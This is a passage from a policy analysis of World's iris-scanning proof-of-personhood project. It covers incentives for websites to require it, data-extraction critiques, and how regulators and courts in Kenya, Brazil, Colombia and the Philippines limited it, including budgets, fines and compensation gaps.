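| The state | Officials, or foreign websites that distrust the state | National courts | Everyone relying on the register loses the proof together |
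| Phone makers | The company, or a government that restricts it | The company, then local privacy or competition law | Little central data to delete, but the phone may lose support |
| Several issuers | Each issuer, the keeper of the shared register, websites | The issuer's local regulator; often nobody for the register | She can move to another issuer if websites let her keep her accounts |

Having several issuers would protect her best, provided at least two operate in her country and the shared register has an appeals procedure. Most websites could tolerate the few extra accounts per person that this allows, but the organisers of an online election would have to choose a single issuer or make the issuers check for duplicates between them.

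### When refusing becomes too expensive

Torpey's article carries the subheading "On a long enough timeline, you will be forced to orb." A website isn't likely to force anyone while it would lose money by doing so. Suppose an average customer is worth *v* to it, fake accounts cost it *L* per customer, and a share *c* of its customers have the proof or would get it. If the proof stopped all the fakes, requiring it would pay when:

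*L* > (1 − *c*) × *v*

About six billion people use the internet, so World's 18 million verified users are 0.3% of the total. Suppose a website with typical visitors required World's proof, and nobody enrolled just to use the site. The requirement would pay only if fraud losses per customer exceeded 99.7% of a customer's value. If 90% of visitors already had the proof, losses of just over 10% would be enough. This is why enrolment could stay voluntary for years and then become hard to refuse fairly quickly.

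The same calculation works against people in countries without Orbs. An American website that earns 98% of its income from places with easy access to an Orb loses at most 2% of that income by shutting out everyone else. It could exclude Kenyans without intending any harm, because they would bring in so little of its revenue.

No major website is known to demand an Orb scan from all its users. Companies can also accept World's weaker checks, which raises *c* without more iris scans. Employers could put pressure on people to enrol sooner than websites do, because an employer's rule affects its staff even if few people elsewhere have enrolled. Axios reported in April that the investment firm VanEck was testing an Orb in its office to verify employees.

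The claim that voluntary enrolment becomes compulsory is well supported for states, because governments have ordered that SIM cards and cooking gas be tied to enrolment in national ID programmes. For World, the claim is still a forecast, and the change would come through market adoption rather than government order. A law requiring that another method be offered at a similar price would prevent this, and would be easier to pass before websites had rebuilt their sign-up pages around one proof.

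### Is this data extraction?

The scholars Nick Couldry and Ulises Mejias popularised the term "data colonialism" in 2019 to describe how companies treat people's lives as raw material to appropriate. Critics have often applied the idea to World, charging that people in poorer countries supplied the biometrics while people in richer ones got the customers, the profits and the control.

Most enrollees probably do live in the Global South, but the published figures don't show where nearly half of them are. Of the 17.9 million people verified by April 2026, about 1.1 million were in North America. That figure probably excludes Mexico, where World had reportedly scanned more than 700,000 people. Thailand, Mexico, Argentina, the city of São Paulo and Kenya account for at least 3.1 million. Colombia and the Philippines might add four million more if the totals reported there count only people scanned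 by an Orb. The available figures for North America, Spain, Portugal, Japan and Singapore come to just under two million.

Most of the companies that World has announced as users of its proof that a user is human are American, such as Zoom, Tinder and Exa. Tools for Humanity is based in San Francisco, and its main investors are American. The Foundation's published documents give enrollees no vote on who sits on its board.

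World's defenders can reply that enrollees received something valuable. At the March 2026 price, the 932 million tokens distributed would be worth about $254 million, slightly more than investors put into Tools for Humanity's shares, and many people sold at higher prices. Iris codes also differ from copper or rubber in that World doesn't sell them on and uses them mainly to stop people from enrolling twice. The company is now turning towards richer countries, which would be odd if poorer people's irises were its most valuable asset.

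Still, "extraction" accurately describes the trials of 2021 and 2022. The early recruits' pictures trained the software now used in American offices, and their numbers helped World present itself to investors as a global network. Most of them got little in return at the time.

"Colonialism" fits less well, because several governments were able to stop the project, and Kenya's courts made World delete the data it had collected. The word best describes how World makes decisions. Tools for Humanity enrolled people in Nairobi, Bogotá and Manila, then chose to build its business in five other countries. The people it had enrolled had no vote on that, and those whose credentials still work now have few places to use them and no Orb nearby if they lose them.

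## What protections lower-income countries have won

People enrolled in World have no vote on how the project runs, but authorities and campaign groups in their countries have forced it to change. Regulators and courts have stopped scanning, banned payment for scans and ordered World to delete data. Kenya's High Court has enforced a duty to assess risks before launch and let organisations sue on behalf of the people World scanned. World has also changed its design and terms, partly in response to regulators.

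Most of these gains apply only to World. If another company offered Brazilians money for iris scans, the country's data protection authority, the ANPD, would have to investigate it and issue a new order.

### What each gain is worth

| Gain | Is it binding? | Did it survive appeal? | Who checks compliance? | Does it bind the next operator? | What did enrolled people get? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
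| Order to stop scanning | Yes, on the companies named | Yes in Colombia and the Dominican Republic; no public ruling in the Philippines | Anyone can see whether a site is open | No | Nothing |
| Ban on paying for scans | Yes, in Brazil and Kenya | Yes in Brazil; no appeal reported in Kenya | The regulator | No | Nothing yet; São Paulo prosecutors want damages |
| Deletion of data | Yes, in Kenya, Colombia and Thailand | Yes in Colombia; no appeal reported in Kenya | The regulator in Kenya, an outside body in Colombia | No | Removal of their data, but no money |
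| Risk assessment before launch | Yes, by law in Kenya | The High Court has enforced it against World and the state | The regulator | Yes | Nothing |
| Right of organisations to sue | Yes, in Kenya | No appeal reported | Courts apply it case by case | Largely | A route to court, but no money so far |
| Changes to World's design or terms | No | Not applicable | Outsiders can read public code but can't inspect every server | No | Better protection for as long as World keeps the changes |

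World appealed the orders in Brazil and Colombia to the authorities that had issued them. No court is known to have reviewed either order since, so both could still be overturned. The Dominican Republic's measures are better tested, because World challenged them in court and lost.

A journalist can visit a mall to see whether the Orbs have gone, and an inspector can test a payment ban by enrolling and waiting for tokens, but nobody can check a deletion of data so directly. Kenya's Data Commissioner, who confirmed the deletion there, was independent of World, but she had reason to want the case closed because a judge had criticised her office for registering the companies. Colombia's requirement for an outside certificate is therefore the better model, provided someone produces the certificate.

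An order in one country can still influence another, because a company that has lost once can't credibly claim to be surprised by the same objection elsewhere. Tools for Humanity had already lost in Nairobi. The Daily Tribune reports that the Philippine privacy commission faulted the company for a lack of due diligence, because it had run into similar privacy problems abroad and repeated them.

The duty to assess risks is the only gain in the table that can protect people before anyone scans them. AB & David's *Privacy Compliance or Breach* explains that Kenyan law counts biometric processing as high-risk, so a company planning it must send the regulator an impact assessment 60 days before starting. The duty applies to any company, not just World, but it relies on the company to come forward. Kenya's 2019 Act already included the duty when World began scanning there, yet World sent its assessment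 more than a year late.

The High Court's ruling should also allow organisations to sue in later cases. Lower courts have to follow it, although another High Court judge could disagree with it.

Nobody scanned in these countries is known to have received compensation for it. Kenyans can claim through the Data Commissioner, who had made 184 compensation orders from 9,061 complaints by January 2026, according to allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026). But each person has to complain individually, because the law doesn't let organisations use that procedure. She would also have to prove that World scanned her, and the deletion that the organisations won destroyed the most direct evidence. The High Court of Kenya noted that the constitution lets judges award damages against private parties, so in the next case the organisations could ask the court to settle compensation before it orders the data destroyed.

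In Brazil, the R$240 million that São Paulo's prosecutors are seeking in collective damages might not reach the people scanned either. Courts there normally pay such damages into a public fund, so those people would depend on the separate claim for individual losses.

Changes that World makes to its own system can benefit people whom no regulator has protected. When it split its iris codes among three parties in 2024, people scanned in Mexico benefited as much as those scanned in Colombia. But World can undo such a change without asking anyone. For example, its draft face check would send a cloud server pictures that now stay on the user's phone.

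### How long people waited

The table measures the time from the first known scans until scanning stopped or an authority ordered it to stop. For Brazil, it starts at the November 2024 opening and leaves out a brief appearance in 2023.

| Country | First scans to halt or order | People enrolled by then | Deletion order to confirmed deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kenya | 26 months | More than 350,000 | 260 days |
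| Colombia | 15 to 21 months | Nearly two million, possibly including app users | No published certificate after 14 months |
| Philippines | 7 to 8 months | "Millions", according to World | No known deletion order |
| Brazil | 3 months | More than 400,000 in the city of São Paulo | No deletion order |
| Thailand | Unclear | 1.2 million | No public proof after a year |
| Indonesia | More than three years | Unclear | No known deletion order |

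The 26 months counted for Kenya end with the government's suspension in August 2023. The regulator began questioning the company after about 11 months and told it to restrict processing after 13, but World continued anyway. The High Court didn't rule until month 47, when it allowed seven days for deletion. The regulator confirmed the deletion on 20 January 2026 (The Star, *Institute welcomes deletion of unlawful data by Worldcoin*), 260 days after the judgment and more than four and a half years after scans made in May 2021.

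Brazil acted almost nine times as fast as Kenya, but World had still scanned more people in Brazil. Paid enrolment is so fast that even a prompt regulator acts too late, which is why notice before launch matters so much. If the ANPD had received 60 days' notice and still taken three months to impose its ban, World would have been scanning for about 30 days instead of 90. At the same pace, it would have enrolled roughly 130,000 people in São Paulo instead of 400,000. If World had been required to wait for the regulator's answer before starting, it would have enrolled nobody.

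### What the regulators have to work with

| Authority | Money | Staff |
|---|---|---|
| Kenya, Office of the Data Protection Commissioner | 860.3 million shillings ($6.7 million) in 2024/25 | About 100 |
| Philippines, National Privacy Commission | 389 million pesos ($6.6 million) proposed for 2026 | 112 in 135 permanent posts |
| Brazil, ANPD | Budget recently increased | No career staff of its own in 2025; 213 temporary staff due in 2026 |

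The Kenyan budget comes from the Office of the Auditor-General's *Report of the Auditor-General on Office of the Data Protection Commissioner* (2025). The Kenyan staff number is an estimate based on the auditor's remark that two employees with disabilities made up about 2% of the workforce. CoinGeek's *DICT seeks over $300M budget for Philippines 2026 digital agenda* gives the Philippine budget, and the Department of Budget and Management's *Staffing Summary* gives the number of posts there.

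These budgets come to about 12 US cents a year for each Kenyan and 6 for each Filipino. The World Foundation raised nearly eight times the Kenyan authority's annual budget in a single token sale in July 2026. KIPPRA, a Kenyan public policy institute, had warned before World's case reached judgment that the authority received far less funding than its counterparts elsewhere, according to The Star's *Low funding, enforcement impeding Kenya's data control* (2024).

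Kenya's authority also has to watch companies other than World. In the year to June 2025, it received 2,071 complaints, reviewed 76 impact assessments and registered nearly 7,000 organisations. It listed losing staff to the industry as a risk, since companies want to hire the same experts.

The authority's five-year plan would cost 12.6 billion shillings, an average of about three times its current budget each year. Citizen Digital's *Kenya strengthens data governance with new ODPC strategic plan* puts the shortfall at 3.7 billion. Data Commissioner Immaculate Kassait said her office would look to "sector and industry players" to help fill the gap (Kenya News Agency, 2025). Funding a regulator with money from companies it may have to punish is a bad idea, although general training paid for by an industry body would be less worrying than a grant from one company.

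Brazil's data protection authority, the ANPD, began with 36 management posts and borrowed all its staff from other public bodies. According to its *Relatório Anual Circunstanciado 2025* (2026), cases that could end in a penalty took an average of 474 days in 2023 and 609 in 2024, and it finished none in 2025. It instead issued a preventive order against World, 73 days after opening the inspection. A small authority can therefore move quickly when it only has to show a risk of serious harm, but it struggles to reach the final rulings on past conduct that people need if they want compensation.

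The ANPD's position is improving. It became a full regulatory agency in September 2025, and a law has since created 200 permanent specialist posts. But on the day the ANPD became an agency, the government also put it in charge of enforcing a new law on children's online safety, so not all the new staff will be free to work on biometrics.

### Small fines and distant servers

Kenya's maximum fine is 5 million shillings (about $39,000) or 1% of annual turnover, whichever is lower. Five million shillings is about 14 shillings for each of the 350,000 enrollees, while World's grant was worth about 7,000. The fine could be even lower because World gave its credential away and was funded by investors, so it could argue that it had almost no turnover.

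The Philippine commission can fine up to 5 million pesos, roughly $86,000, for a single violation. Brazil's limit is higher, at R$50 million ($8.7 million), but a fine there also can't exceed 2% of the company's Brazilian revenue. Neither fine would deter a project with World's funds. Stop orders work better because World can't make up for lost enrolments by paying.

Kenya collected little from the companies it fined. Its data protection authority's accounts for 2024/25 show about 57 million shillings from registration fees and only 754,454 shillings (about $5,800) from fines and penalties.

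Storing data abroad makes it harder to check whether companies have obeyed an order. KIPPRA wants Kenya to build data centres so that companies can process more data at home, where officials could inspect it without travelling to Germany. But this would do little for World's present system, in which any two of three shares are enough to rebuild an iris code. If one share were stored in Nairobi, Kenya could destroy it, but the code could still be rebuilt from the other two. A government would need to control two shares to be sure of destroying the codes, and could then also read them. Kenyans who distrust the state with their biometrics might object to that. An outside inspector with access to all three parties holding the shares would be safer.

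### Regulators who depend on the ministry

A regulator can end up opposing a ministry that wants the investment, as the Philippine privacy commission did with the technology department it is attached to. Kenya's authority is funded through the government's technology department and complained of late payments in its annual report. A commissioner planning a long case has to consider who will fund it, although nobody has shown that either department withheld money to protect World.

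Who heads the regulator also matters. If Tools for Humanity is right that new leadership changed the Philippine commission's view of the company, the protection that Filipinos won in 2025 depended partly on an appointment. Kenya now faces the same uncertainty, because Kassait's six-year term was due to end in November 2026, and allAfrica reported in August that the search for a successor had begun. The law bars a second term, so at least a commissioner doesn't have to please the government to keep her job.

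### Rules for the next company

General rules would save regulators from starting again with each company. Kenya's authority has published guidance on biometric data, under which people must understand how an organisation uses their data and be able to control it. Its guidance on consent adds that people must be free to withdraw without fearing bad consequences. AB & David, a law firm, points out that someone who had taken World's tokens might have been afraid to withdraw in case World asked for the tokens back. Such guidance helps courts interpret the law, but it isn't law itself.

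The authority has also begun reviewing the Data Protection Act, but the legislation it sought on the commercial use of personal data doesn't appear to have followed by late 2026. A company that wanted to pay Kenyans for their biometrics would still not know how a court would rule on the practice.

Brazil's data protection authority, the ANPD, began work on a rule for biometric data in June 2024, five months before World opened in São Paulo. Machado and Vieira (2026), in *Balanço da Agenda Regulatória 2025–2026*, describe a public call for evidence in mid-2025 and an online seminar that December. At the end of June 2026, the ANPD was still working out which problems the rule should address. A rule on impact assessments was further along, while work on consent guidance was not due to begin until the second half of 2026.

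Two other Brazilian projects could matter just as much to World ID holders. The ANPD's board has a draft guide on when data counts as anonymous, which could settle whether fragments of an iris code are still personal data. Staff are also drafting AI rules that cover the right to have an automated decision reviewed, which people would need if an Orb wrongly rejected them as duplicates.

The African Union's Malabo Convention on cybersecurity and data protection is potentially stronger than any of these. It requires a company to get the national authority's permission before processing biometric data, whereas Kenya only requires the company to submit an assessment. The convention came into force in 2023 but binds only the countries that ratify it. Kenya had not ratified it by mid-2025, though its authority had sent the Cabinet a memo on ratifying international conventions and was waiting for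 approval. The protection also depends on how well officials review applications, and Kenya's authority has about 100 staff for all its work.

The Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), which includes the Philippines, Thailand and Indonesia, has had a data protection framework since 2016, but it expressly creates no legal obligations. ASEAN's guide to AI governance is also voluntary. Neither document would have let the Philippine commission ask Thailand to enforce an order.

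### The person a website turns away

None of these rules appears to cover foreign websites that require proof of personhood, or to establish who is responsible for an AI agent that carries someone's proof. They also don't give people a general right to an alternative without biometrics. India's Aadhaar law provides one for state benefits, but it doesn't help an Indian when a private website requires an Orb scan.

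Better data protection law wouldn't fully close this gap, because it governs what organisations do with people's data. Suppose a website turns away a woman in Nairobi because she has no World ID. The site may have collected almost nothing about her, so she would have little data to see, correct or delete. Her complaint is about access to a service, which is more a matter for consumer, competition or equality law. A consumer agency in the Dominican Republic has already acted against World.

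Kenya's consent guidance might help someone who already has a World ID. If a bank relied on her consent and threatened to close her account when she withdrew it, she could argue that she had never consented freely. The argument would fail if the bank had another legal ground, such as preventing fraud.

Brazil's new law on children's safety applies to foreign websites, but it pushes them to ask for more proof. Machado and Vieira explain that sites with adult content must use a reliable age check and may no longer simply trust visitors to state their own age. An age check doesn't need to establish that a visitor is unique, so it doesn't require an iris scan. The ANPD consulted on a guide to age checks between May and July 2026, and could use it to require sites to offer at least one method that doesn't involve a face or an iris. The guide would be the easiest place to establish a right to such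 a method, even if the right covered only age checks.

A person who lends an agent her proof that she is human can also lose control of how the agent uses it. Kenya, Brazil and the Philippines could each require issuers to let her see every agent registered in her name and cancel any of them immediately. They could add this to their rules for issuers without having to regulate every website.

### Do the bans cost more than they save?

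Tools for Humanity argues that orders like these hurt the people they are meant to help. It told the Daily Tribune that the Philippine order could deny millions of people a technology that protects them from scams, identity theft and AI-driven fraud, and that the order came after major investments in the country. Enrollees lose the grant, and World said more than 1,000 Filipinos worked on the project.

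A Kenyan who hadn't yet enrolled in August 2023 missed out on a payment worth nearly half a month's minimum wage. For another 350,000 people, the combined loss would have been about $17.5 million at the token's price then. The token has since fallen, and at the 27 cents that investors paid in March 2026, those grants of 25 tokens each would be worth about $2.4 million in total, or less than $7 per person. Most of the loss was a one-off payment rather than continuing income.

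The company supplied the jobs figure without saying how many were full-time. Much of the work was enrolling people, which declines once most interested people have enrolled. Tools for Humanity decided in June 2026 to concentrate on five other countries, so many of the jobs might have ended anyway.

The claim about fraud is the weakest of the three, at least for 2025. A World ID protects someone only where a website or bank checks for it, and few of the services Filipinos used did so at the time. It also doesn't stop common scams, because a fraudster who tricks a pensioner into reading out her banking code can have a valid World ID too. World offered no measurements showing that fraud had fallen among Filipinos who enrolled.

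This argument could become stronger if banks and employers adopt the proof, because being unverified would then be a greater disadvantage. Verified people already get free searches from Exa that a developer in Nairobi has to pay for. Regulators should therefore consider how much choice their orders leave people. Brazil's ban on payment removed the inducement but still allowed anyone who wanted a scan to have one, so most of the disadvantage there came from World's decision to leave.

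Colombia's permanent closure is harder to defend, because it also shuts out an adult in Bogotá who has read the terms and wants a World ID without being paid to enrol. The regulator can reply that World had more than a year during the investigation to fix its consent process, but that is a better reason for a long suspension than for a permanent one. Kenya's approach seems better, because the court had World delete the data it had collected unlawfully but left it a lawful way to return.
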